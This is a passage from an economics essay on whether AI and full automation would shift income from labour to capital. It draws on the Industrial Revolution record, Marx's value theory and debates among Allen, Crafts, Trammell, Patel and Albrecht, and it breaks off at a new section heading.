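Suppose a weaver earns 10 shillings a week, spends it all on bread, and makes 20 yards of cloth that sell for a shilling each. If we ignore materials, labour's share is half. A better loom then doubles output to 40 yards, and the price of cloth halves. The cloth still sells for 20 shillings in total and the weaver still earns 10, so labour's share is unchanged. The wage would now buy twice as much cloth, but the weaver spends it on bread and can buy no more than before, even though output per worker has doubled.

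In this example the gain has gone to people who buy cloth, and the employer has not gained at the weaver's expense. Many buyers of British cloth lived abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44%.

In the 2020 discussion paper that preceded the article, Crafts set out both measures, with 1770 as 100:

| | Output per worker | Wage measured in what workers bought | Wage measured in what Britain produced |
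|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 |

The middle column is the right one for living standards, and it still lags behind output in 1840. But the gap is smaller than in Allen's headline figures. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by 38% between 1780 and 1840 instead of 46%, and notes that Allen's own price index gives a wage increase of 18% instead of 12%.

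The last column determines labour's share, which on these figures was 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Capital's share rose from 17% to 31%, while landlords' share fell by about as much. The rate of exploitation, with rent included, was about 65% in both 1770 and 1860.

Allen has a partial answer, because shares calculated in money need no price index. On that basis he also found that labour's share fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but he used older estimates of national income than Crafts did. The evidence that living standards lagged behind output is therefore stronger than the evidence that income shifted from labour to capital. The rise in the rate of profit is less disputed, since Crafts also finds one, from about 10% to 17%.

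If Crafts is right about labour's share, Allen's model also has less support, because Allen inferred the low elasticity of substitution from how the shares changed.

This dispute now matters to people arguing about AI. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from the pro-technology think tank ITIF, calls the pessimistic history contested at best and possibly wrong. But Crafts's results are only modestly reassuring. He found that wages grew slowly largely because productivity grew slowly, at about 0.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, when steam power contributed almost nothing to that growth. He also considers any rise in wages an achievement, because population growth had tripled, which on earlier experience should have cut real wages by about a quarter. He concludes that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving progress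 need to look elsewhere, which would make the period a poor precedent for both pessimists and optimists about AI.

### The handloom weavers

National averages show little about what happened to the people whose work the machines took over. The cotton industry mechanised spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Acemoglu and Johnson describe this as excellent news for weavers, who worked at home on handlooms and now had plenty of cheap yarn. Weaving was easy to learn and a loom was affordable, so thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. The number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. In the best years they reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Up to this point, events matched what supporters of the compensation theory claimed.

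Then factory owners began to install power looms. Handloom weavers' pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, a drop of more than half after adjusting for prices. By the 1830s they earned even less and, by most accounts, worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

The power loom cannot explain all of this fall. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, when factories employed 11,000 weavers, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. Overcrowding was probably a large part of the problem before 1820, since the number of handloom weavers rose by 30% while their pay collapsed. Many of the people competing for the work were spinners whom machines had displaced, which resembles Marx's reserve army. By the mid-1820s a power loom could produce up to 7.5 times as much as a handloom, and the trade's decline became irreversible. Only 40,000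 handloom weavers were left in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862.

Total employment in cotton rose slightly, from 366,000 factory workers and handloom weavers in 1820 to 371,000 in 1850. But most early factory workers were women and children, so the new jobs often went to different people, as Marx argued they would. Factory workers' real wages fell by about 10% between 1806 and 1820 and rose little over the next thirty years.

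Some weavers stayed at their looms even when factories paid more. In 1820 a factory worker earned about 124 pence a week, a quarter more than a handloom weaver. They probably stayed mainly because factories had too few vacancies and Lancashire, where many weavers lived, had no other booming industry. But the historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, emphasised what weavers stood to lose. At home the family worked together, chose its own mealtimes and could talk or sing at the loom. A weaver who moved to the mill gave up being his own master and became a "hand" whose day the employer controlled.

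Wage statistics don't measure this loss of autonomy or the damage to health. The Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work* puts life expectancy at birth in the 1810s at about 32 years in large towns and 43 in the countryside. Fifty years later it was 33 in large towns and 46 in the countryside. A family that moved to a mill town for higher pay could easily have been worse off.

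### New tasks and worker power

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from this history that workers share in the gains from machinery if it creates enough new demand for labour, chiefly through new tasks, and if they have the power to claim part of the proceeds.

The weavers of 1820 had few new jobs to move into and little bargaining or political power. Employers had already mechanised spinning, so cheaper weaving created few spinning jobs. Clothing was also too small a part of household budgets for the savings to create many jobs in other industries. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, factory owners informally agreed not to hire people who quit a neighbouring mill, and fewer than one man in ten could vote.

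Demand for workers and workers' power both grew after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of jobs, and factories hired more designers, mechanics and clerks. Trade unions gained the power to negotiate, and Parliament extended the vote.

New tasks explain the timing of the wage recovery better than worker power does. Historians largely agree that real wages were rising steadily from the middle or late 1830s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867 and unions did not have secure legal status until 1871. Worker power therefore did not start the recovery, though it may help explain why wages grew faster than output after 1860. New kinds of work were spreading before workers gained these rights. Crafts reports that lower-middle-class families increased from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6% to 15.4% of all families. Allen's explanation also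 fits the timing, and it is compatible with the new-tasks explanation because a railway needs both capital and staff.

### Absolute and relative impoverishment

Whether this history refutes Marx depends on whether he predicted absolute or relative impoverishment. Absolute impoverishment means that workers can buy less than before, while relative impoverishment means that their share of output falls, even if they can buy more. For example, if output per worker doubles and real wages rise by half, workers can buy more, but their share of output falls by a quarter.

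In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels predicted absolute impoverishment, with the modern worker sinking into pauperism instead of rising with the progress of industry. In *Capital*, Marx instead predicted relative impoverishment, which he combined with claims about overwork, insecurity and loss of control. In his example of the wage that falls from 5 shillings to 3, the worker consumes as much as before and the employer keeps the whole gain. Marx also allowed that workers might consume more while their share fell, and he held that their situation would get worse whether their pay was high or low. He expected outright destitution mainly in the poorest part of the reserve army.

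The handloom weavers suffered absolute impoverishment, but British workers as a whole did not, even on Allen's figures. Relative impoverishment is harder to judge, because it was severe in the first half of the nineteenth century on Allen's figures but did not happen on Crafts's. Even Allen finds that labour's share had recovered to its late-eighteenth-century level by about 1900. When Marx published *Capital* in 1867, real wages had been rising for roughly thirty years.

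The prediction in the *Manifesto* was less accurate for the twentieth century. British and American workers can now buy several times as much as workers could in 1900, and they work shorter hours.

The American record since 1980 looks more like the one Marx expected in *Capital*. Acemoglu and Johnson note that the real wages of less educated workers have fallen significantly. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, household income after inflation rose by 165% in the highest income group and 38% in the lowest between 1981 and 2021. These figures include income from property as well as pay, and part of the gap is between well-paid and badly paid workers, which a theory of two classes does not explain. The cause is also disputed. Acemoglu and Johnson put much of the blame on automation, while the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes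 technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policies that weakened workers' bargaining position, and little of it to technology.

Some people expect AI to hold down wages more than it destroys jobs. Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026) makes this case from the left, arguing that employers will use AI to reduce the skill that jobs require. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, has a similar theory, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*. So far, the ADP payroll data suggest the opposite, since hiring has adjusted and base pay has not.

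### If AI can do the new tasks too

British wages recovered because the new machines needed workers to run them. In Allen's model, a second machine is nearly useless without a second worker, so as capital accumulated, labour became scarce and wages rose. The Caixin essay *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' Pause Happen Again?", 2026) points out that AI can replace workers as well as assist them. If each new machine can also do the operator's job, capitalists would still reinvest their profits, but the machines they bought would compete with workers and hold wages down.

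The essay also notes that modern financial markets raise money much faster than Victorian savers did, so a shortage of capital might not last for decades. In Allen's model, raising capital faster would shorten the pause in wage growth, but it would only make workers compete with AI sooner if AI replaces them.

New tasks might not help either. The railways hired drivers, signalmen and clerks because no machine of the time could do those jobs. The economist Anton Korinek told Knowable Magazine that AI capable of any cognitive task might leave few roles that only people can fill, and that wages could fall significantly unless governments step in. Some work would remain for a time, and Korinek gives childcare, psychotherapy and religious counselling as examples. Richer customers might pay well for these services. But people displaced from other jobs would compete for the same work, much as the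 spinners crowded into weaving, and this could keep pay low even where machines could not do the job.

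## The split of income between labour and capital under full automation

Mainstream economists can reach a forecast much like Marx's without the labour theory of value. In their standard account, competition makes firms pay for labour and capital according to what a little more of each would add to output, regardless of which creates value. The forecast depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how much firms change their mix of equipment and labour when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, σ is 0.5 if firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker and 2 if they use 20% more. Allen put σ at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810.

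### How substitution determines the shares

Economists often describe output with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. One more unit of capital adds aK^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ) to output, and under competition this is what its owner earns. One more worker adds (1 − a)L^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ), which is the wage. Multiplying the return by K and the wage by L gives the total income of each side, and dividing one by the other gives

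capital income / labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so capital's share falls as capital per worker grows. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises. If σ is 1, the shares stay constant.

Suppose capital receives one third of income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold while technology stays the same. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to 0.005, and capital's share drops to about 0.5%. With σ = 2 the exponent is 0.5, the ratio rises tenfold to 5, and capital's share rises to about 83%. The same formula gives wages and returns:

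| σ | Capital's share | Output per worker | Wage | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high | 0.02% of its old level |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 4.6% of its old level |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times as high | 4 times as high | 40% of its old level |
| Infinite | 98% | 34 times as high | unchanged | unchanged |

The row for σ = 2 shows the kind of relative impoverishment Marx predicted in *Capital*. The rate of exploitation rises from 50% to 500%, although workers can buy four times as much as before. In the last row, machines are perfect substitutes for workers, and wages stay the same while output grows 34-fold.

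Capital per worker has grown greatly in real economies since 1800, but capital's share has not collapsed as in the first row. If σ is low, the explanation is that technology changed. Inventions let each worker use more equipment, which has the same effect in the formula as adding workers.

### Piketty's claim about the past

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. The rich save more and earn higher returns, so their capital grows quickly. But if σ is below 1, each new machine eventually reduces the income from existing machines by more than it adds, and total capital income falls. Piketty's argument therefore holds only if σ has long been above 1.

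Most economists think the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, surveys the evidence. It cites a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Studies of individual firms and industries support the same conclusion, as do comparisons between technologically advanced countries, where capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in countries with more capital per worker.

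Trammell and Patel add two indirect arguments that capital has not been able to replace labour freely. First, inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. If an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. Second, growth has been fairly steady in the leading economies. If capital could replace labour freely, saving alone could sustain growth, and each improvement in technology could raise the growth rate permanently.

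Piketty's main evidence for a σ above 1 is a weak basis for overturning several decades of lower estimates. It came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since. Capital's share of income was also lower then, whereas with a σ below 1, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share. But both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, which may have reduced its share. The economist Matthew Rognlie also found that the capital stock and capital's share moved in opposite directions, as a σ below 1 implies, once he corrected for depreciation and prices and excluded housing.

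### When machines no longer need workers

All these estimates describe machines that people had to build, operate or repair, so they are poor evidence about machines that need no human labour. Even the most automated industries depend on labour somewhere. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that about half of what Americans pay for computers and electronics goes to labour, counting the whole supply chain.

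Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because AI and robots will raise σ above 1. A robot that can build, run and mend other robots stays useful however many there are. Their forecast that capital's share will then approach 100% has four main premises:

- Machines can produce every good and service, or something that customers accept as a close substitute.
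- Savers keep building machines, so capital grows much faster than the workforce.
- Land, energy and materials do not become a bottleneck for a long time. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income today.
- Governments do not redistribute capital or the income from it.

They do not say when this will happen. Their definition of full automation is looser than the one used here, since they allow that people may still work and even earn very high wages. They add that the rich save more and have access to better investments, but this affects who owns capital, not capital's share of total income.

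The case for the first premise resembles Marx's rule for when an employer buys a machine. Suppose a machine that fully replaces a worker costs $1 million a year. At today's wages almost nobody would buy one. But if the economy keeps growing and labour's share of income stays constant, the average wage will eventually pass $1 million, and the machine will be worth buying. The argument holds only if the machine's price does not rise along with wages. If people still do much of the work of making the machine, its price will rise, so the argument is strongest for machines that other machines build.

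### A rising share and a share of 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could make it easy to substitute capital for labour and could raise capital's share to 50%, 60% or even 70%. But he thinks Trammell and Patel are too quick to conclude that a rising share will reach 100%. He argues that labour's share can vanish only if labour becomes worthless or capital grows without limit relative to labour.

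If σ is infinite, so that machines are perfect substitutes for workers, workers still earn what it would cost to have a machine do the job, as in the last row of the table. Albrecht is therefore not quite right that labour becomes worthless in this case. The wage might be too low to live on, but labour's share reaches zero only if machines multiply endlessly or become free. Albrecht's broader point is that people keep some value as long as they have a comparative advantage in something. Patel has since replied that AI systems may work so fast, and communicate in such unfamiliar ways, that fitting a person into the process would cost more than the person's work was worth.

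Albrecht's argument about unlimited growth is stronger. People invest only if they expect a return that covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year. Accumulation stops if it pushes the return below that level.

In the example with σ = 2, suppose capital initially earns 12% a year before depreciation, equipment loses 5% of its value a year, and savers want a 3% return after depreciation. Capital then accumulates only while it earns more than 8%. Its return falls as it accumulates, reaching 8% once capital per worker has quadrupled. Accumulation stops there, with capital's share at 50%, long before the hundredfold increase in the table. For capital to keep growing forever, it would have to earn more than 24% at the start.

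Faster progress raises the hurdle because it makes equipment obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, depreciate by 30% a year. Albrecht adds 3% for waiting, which gives a hurdle of 33%. In the example, capital would then have to earn about 100% a year at the start for accumulation never to stop.

Trammell and Patel think that interest rates under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5%, and that a robot factory that could copy itself within a year might well earn 100%. Older capital also need not become obsolete as AI improves. Patel observed in June 2026 that an H100, an Nvidia chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better AI models had made each chip more useful. But a temporary shortage of chips could also raise rents, so this is weak evidence about returns once chips are plentiful.

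Albrecht's 33% is the annual rent a buyer needs as a percentage of the robot's price, and that price may be falling. If a robot costs $10,000 this year and $7,000 next year, this year's buyer needs about $3,300 in annual rent, but next year's buyer needs only about $2,300. Savers may therefore keep buying robots even as each one earns less, provided that the earnings from an extra robot fall no faster than its price, so obsolescence alone does not limit the amount of capital.

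The same hurdle is a problem for Trammell and Patel's proposed remedy, a progressive global tax on capital. Suppose governments in the example tax the net return at 25%. Savers who insist on 3% after tax now need 4% before tax, so capital per worker grows 2.6-fold instead of fourfold, and wages end up 10% lower than without the tax. The revenue would not make up for this even if workers received all of it. Trammell and Patel concede that a capital tax would slow growth, but think limiting inequality would be worth it. Albrecht's objection is most convincing during the transition, because once labour receives only a small part of income, workers can gain much more from the revenue than they can lose in wages.

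### Work that people want people to do

How fast the value of an extra robot falls depends on what people want to buy. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson argues that people want other people, and that this will create an economy for human labour "precisely because it is labor". For example, he expects audiences to prefer human podcasters, and he expects AI-generated pictures to make human art more valuable. He also points to American farming, which employed 81% of workers in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, while new and better-paid kinds of work appeared. The farm example supports his argument less well than the podcast example, because people left the farms for jobs that no machine could do at the time.

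Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, gave Patel a more careful version in the June 2026 interview, in which Trammell also took part. Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that customers value partly because a person was involved. The sector includes more than performers. AI could take over most of a doctor's tasks, but the doctor would still have a job if patients will pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them.

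Labour's share could then rise because machines had become more productive. Suppose a household spends $60 on goods made entirely by machines and $40 on human services. Machine output then increases tenfold, and the price of machine-made goods falls by 95% because people have little use for the extra output. The household now spends $30 on ten times as many machine-made goods and has $70 left for human services, so labour's share rises from 40% to 70%. If the household wanted thirty times as many machine-made goods at the lower price, it would spend $90 on them, and labour's share would fall to 10%.

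In such an economy, the formula for income shares still holds, but machines alone produce one kind of good and people alone produce the other, so σ now measures how readily customers replace human services with machine-made goods. This depends on taste rather than engineering, and a century of estimates from factories provides little evidence about its value.

Some evidence suggests that demand for machine output can fall behind supply. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet according to work by the economist Chad Jones that Patel mentioned, the share of the economy spent on computing has declined. Trammell's pessimistic version of Moore's law is that the value of computation halves every 18 months. AI may have reversed this for now, since the rent on H100 chips is rising.

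Evidence on the demand for human work is thinner. Imas and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, people paid much more if they believed a person had made it. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the price of the AI-made print hardly changed. If other human work also loses value when it is copied, one popular artist cannot supply the whole market, and many people will have jobs. But Thompson's own example of podcasting suggests the opposite, since one podcaster can serve millions of listeners.

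Trammell expects capital's share to rise anyway. He suggests that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and spending on singers stayed negligible. He also argues that people who always want more machines will save more than people who are content with human services, and so will eventually own most of the wealth. Still, he agrees that fully automating some goods could move capital's share either way. Imas declines to forecast the share because nobody has collected data on how much customers would pay to keep a person involved.

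Thompson further argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it should not matter who owns the robots. But someone with neither wages nor capital would need a transfer to buy even cheap goods. He also doubts that AI with such abilities would remain under human control and subject to today's property laws. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that present owners would keep their claims. If he is right, machines could still produce nearly all of the economy's output, but today's shareholders might not receive the income.

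### The official figures

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labour received 53.0% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Over the past year, hourly pay still rose by 1.0% after inflation, but output per hour rose by 2.1%.

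Most of the decline in labour's share since 2000 came before generative AI. The index numbers in the bureau's release imply that the share was about 56.5% in 2017 and 54.5% in 2024. On these figures, about seven of the eleven percentage points had been lost by 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, although the figure for 2000 comes from an older version of the data.

The recent fall in labour's share does not look much like the result of automation either. Machines that make production cheaper should hold prices down, but most of the past year's decline came in the second quarter of 2026, when the prices businesses received for their output rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and hourly pay rose at 4.0%.

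Small movements in the labour share may also disappear when the data are revised. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter. By November, it had raised its estimate of that quarter's pay growth from 2.6% to 4.0%. The revised index numbers imply a second-quarter share of about 53.3%, so the third quarter's 53.0% became the new record low.

The level is uncertain as well, because self-employed people earn both wages and profit. The bureau assumes that an hour of their labour is worth the same as an employee's in the same sector, and it leaves out government, non-profit organisations and households. A simpler measure counts only employees' pay and benefits but covers the whole economy. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by this measure,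 labour received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, while corporate profits took a record share. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Both measures count the money spent replacing worn-out equipment as part of capital's share, although it does not make owners richer. If firms spend more on chips that lose 30% of their value a year, labour's share of gross output can fall without owners gaining as much as workers lose. Imas also mentioned research that found no long-run decline in America's labour share once it kept the accounting rules constant.

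Europe does not show the same decline. The profit share of euro area companies outside finance, which falls when pay or production taxes take more of what they produce, was stable at 39.5% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Eurostat (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 it fell from a revised 39.7% to 38.6% because pay and taxes rose while output fell, according to Cyprus Mail's *Euro area household saving rate remains steady in early 2026* (2026). European firms can buy the same AI systems as American ones, so the technology alone does not explain the American record low. However, American companies receive much of the profit from selling AI, and European firms may have been slower to use it.

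The Office for National Statistics (2024) found that labour's share of income in Britain rose by just under 6 percentage points over about 25 years, and suggested that minimum wages, a tight labour market, more graduates and higher pension contributions were likely reasons. The result depends heavily on the starting year. Economics Observatory's *What share of the economic pie goes to workers* starts in 1981 and finds a fall of two points.

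None of these sources estimates how much of the change in labour's share is due to AI. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) links the new low to the AI boom, but also reports that workers' bargaining position has worsened since the pandemic. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the jobs website's research arm, lists early effects of AI as just one possible reason for recent productivity growth, along with greater efficiency and better allocation of workers. Imas said of the Yale Budget Lab's employment studies that "you really have to squint to see anything happening".

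Even a clear fall in labour's share would not prove that σ had risen above 1. In the task model, labour's share falls whenever machines take over tasks and too few new tasks for workers appear. It also falls when firms gain the power to charge more, since official statistics count the extra profit as income from capital. To separate these causes, economists need to compare industries that use a lot of AI with those that use little. They cannot yet do this with British data, because the ONS estimates each industry's pay after 2023 from growth rates for the whole economy.

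## Whether machines can create value

In the models used to forecast capital's share of income, machines and workers both add to output, and capital and labour are paid according to what each adds. Marx held instead that only living labour adds new value, and that a machine merely passes its own value on to the product.

### Value, output and price

Marx accepted that machines, like nature and animals, create physical output, as Heteconomist's *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy* stresses. He distinguished this output from its value, which is the labour time it requires, and from its price, which is what it sells for. Much of the confusion about Marx and AI comes from mixing up the three.

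Suppose a robot costs £100,000 and makes 100,000 chairs before it wears out. It passes on £1 of value to each chair. If an upgrade lets it make 200,000 chairs, it passes on 50p to each, which is still £100,000 in total. The value it passes on depends on what it would cost to replace the robot today. If new methods halve the labour needed to build one, the robot already in the factory passes on only half as much from then on, and its owner bears the loss.

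Price can also differ from value. In volume I of *Capital*, Marx assumed that the two match. In volume III, he let capital move between industries until they all earned the same rate of profit. Heteconomist applies this to an economy with one industry that uses only robots and another that also employs people:

| Industry | c | v | s | Value | Price | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
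| Robots only | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $125 | $25 | 25% |
| Workers and machines | $20 | $40 | $40 | $100 | $75 | $15 | 25% |
| Both together | $120 | $40 | $40 | $200 | $200 | $40 | 25% |

The robot owners make $25, all of it from surplus that workers in the other industry produced. A very profitable company with almost no staff is therefore no evidence against Marx. He thought that total profit had to equal total surplus value, and total price had to equal total value, across the whole economy. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether both equalities can hold once firms buy their inputs at market prices.

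### The argument for labour as the only source

Marx's argument has five steps:

1. Across the whole economy, competition makes goods sell for the labour time they require.
2. A machine is one of these goods, so its buyer pays its full value and recovers that sum as the machine wears out.
3. Employers also pay the full value of labour power, which is the cost of keeping a worker.
4. The value a worker adds in a day does not depend on the cost of the worker's keep, and is normally greater.
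5. Employers as a whole make a profit, so the profit comes from labour.

Critics object that this treats machines and workers differently without good reason, because a machine's cost does not determine how much it can produce either. The economist Steve Keen regards the assumption as arbitrary, according to *A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (2022), a letter in the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut. Gil Schaeffer, in Cosmonaut's *Comment on “Why Machines Don’t Create Value”* (2021), adds that a machine's price includes the profit its maker expects, so the price reflects more than labour time.

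Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, defends treating machines differently from workers by appealing to competition. If a robot produced goods worth more than the robot cost, investors would build more robots until the price of the goods only just covered the cost of the robot. Ross argues that workers are different because they have only their ability to work to sell and must accept a wage close to subsistence.

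But competition lowers the return on robots only to what investors could earn elsewhere, because at that point they stop building more. That return need not be zero, and in Heteconomist's table it is 25%. A saver who wants 3% a year will not buy a robot that only pays back its price.

### A robot that does exactly a worker's job

In *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), Ian Wright tests Marx's claim with a thought experiment. A taxi company hides its driver in a box. Passengers can still give directions and pay by card. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that drives exactly the same way and costs as much as the driver's wages. Passengers notice nothing and the company's profit is unchanged, so the robot now appears to produce the surplus.

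The same thing happens if the robot is rented equipment in a factory. The small firm spends £50 on machines and materials and £50 on wages, and sells its product for £150. If it rents robots for £50 instead of hiring people, it still makes a £50 profit. Marx could reply that this profit now comes from workers elsewhere. His theory and the mainstream one give different answers only when every firm replaces its workers with robots. Marx's theory then implies that nobody adds new value, the product is worth the £100 it cost, and profit disappears.

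Wright defends Marx but thinks most Marxist replies to the taxi case fail. One reply is that value is a social relation between people, but this only restates the theory. Another is that human labour goes into every product, but so do tools and materials. Nor does it help to say that people build the machines, since they use earlier machines to do it. The last reply is that workers can stop profit by going on strike, but profit also stops when machines break down.

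The philosopher George Caffentzis made a more careful argument about strikes in his 1997 essay "Why Machines Cannot Create Value". He reasoned that a computer can in principle follow any procedure a worker can, so no special skill can explain why workers create value and machines do not. He concluded that the difference must be the worker's capacity to refuse. Wright's comparison of strikes with breakdowns does not fully answer this, because a broken machine does not hold out for a larger share of the product. But refusal explains only why wages and effort are open to dispute, and an employer would presumably expect more profit from a machine that never refused.

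According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Marxist theories of AI, Caffentzis also argued that when one industry uses more machinery per worker, another always uses less. This would make sense if automated industries had to draw their profits from labour-intensive ones. Service jobs have grown greatly since the 1980s, as this argument would suggest. But service jobs also grow when machine-made goods get cheaper and people spend the savings on services, and that explanation doesn't depend on a theory of value.

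Wright's own solution is that Marx was explaining changes in profit, not its level. If restaurants start to want home deliveries, human drivers notice and carry meals between passengers, while the robots go on carrying only passengers. Wright says people have "universal causal powers" because they can find ways to work harder or smarter in any job, while a machine can do only particular things.

This differs from Marx's claim that labour was the source of all profit, including profit that stays the same every year. Ross objects that Wright also confuses profit with productivity, because output can rise while profit falls if wages rise too. Ross's example is Albert Einstein, who worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. Ross argues that Einstein's physics was a tremendous source of profit under Wright's theory, but that only his paid work contributed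 under Marx's. The example is awkward because the patent office was a government agency and made no profit.

Wright's solution also depends on what machines can do. A reader pointed out that engineers could upgrade the robots to notice new demand. In *Ian Wright Responds on Machines and Value* (2021), Wright replied that only people could then improve the upgraded robots. This was a fairly safe assumption in 2021, but OpenAI's agents now complete many research assignments without help, and the company's research is largely about improving AI.

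Wright anticipated such machines. He called them "hybrid capital", which can produce surplus value for a limited time before becoming obsolete, and he thought the distinction between human and machine labour would probably disappear eventually. If value comes from the power to improve production, some of today's AI agents probably already create a little.

### Enslaved workers and robots that copy themselves

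Ross argues instead that value arises from a relationship between owners and people who must sell their labour power, and has nothing to do with special human abilities. A company buys a machine outright, as a slaveholder buys a person, and Ross concludes that neither the machine nor the enslaved person produces surplus value, whatever they can do. Advances in AI cannot refute this version of the theory, because even an AI as inventive as Einstein would be constant capital as long as a company owned it.

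This version also has a strange implication for slavery. Suppose a hired worker and an enslaved worker pick the same amount of cotton on neighbouring farms, and a Lancashire mill buys both lots at the same price. On Ross's reading, only the hired worker has produced surplus value. The slaveholder's profit must then come from wage workers elsewhere, like the robot owners' profit in Heteconomist's table. This is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test, since any profit made without wage labour can count as a transfer.

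Marx's remarks are less clear-cut than Ross suggests. He treated a purchased slave much like fixed capital, equipment that a business buys once and uses for years. But in volume III he described the price of a slave as the profit the buyer expects to extract, paid in advance, which assumes that there is a profit to extract.

Ross then imagines a robot that can reproduce itself. It works ten hours a day, spending four on its own maintenance and reproduction and six on making a widget. Ross argues that competition would drive the widget's price to zero because the robot costs nothing to produce, so the owner would have plenty of widgets but no profit.

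However, the robot could have spent those six hours building more robots. An owner who uses it to make widgets instead will want something in return, so the price reaches zero only when people already have as many robots as they want. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev showed in 1898 that an economy could in principle make a profit with no human labour.

### An AI that sells its own labour power

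If ownership is what matters, an AI that owned itself might count as a worker. Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff considered this possibility in *Inhuman Power* (2019). Marx thought that creativity, imagination and adaptability set human labour apart from the activity of animals and machines. According to Bozkurt's 2023 review, the book argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could reason flexibly in unfamiliar fields, might eventually have these qualities too.

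*Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* reports the view that an AGI's ability to work as people do would not by itself mean that it created value. A company that bought an AGI would own a piece of fixed capital, which would save labour and make goods cheaper like any other machine.

To create value, the AGI would have to become a proletarian. It would need the legal standing to sell its labour power, and it would have to depend on wages, for example to buy its own electricity and computing power. Capitalism could then continue without people. In a passage that Khreiche quotes in *Book Review* (2020), the book describes humanity in this scenario "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital".

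An AI that owned itself and sold translations directly to customers would be self-employed in Marx's terms, and nobody would be taking a surplus from it. If a firm instead paid the AI $4 an hour, just enough to cover its electricity and computing, and sold each hour's work for $10, the AI would be in the position of Marx's factory worker, and the firm's $6 would be surplus value.

But a week earlier the firm may have owned the same software, paid the same $4 to run it and sold the same work for $10. If the whole economy ran on such software, Ross's reading would imply that total profit was zero while firms owned the AI and became positive once the AI was freed. We should expect profit to fall instead, because a freed AI could demand more than its running costs.

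The most serious difficulty for the view that legal status decides what creates value is that it is unclear why the price would stay at $10 when firms hire the AI for $4. A defender could answer that competition would already have pushed the price down from $10 to $4 while firms owned the software, but firms that hire the AI have the same costs and face the same competition.

### Energy in place of labour

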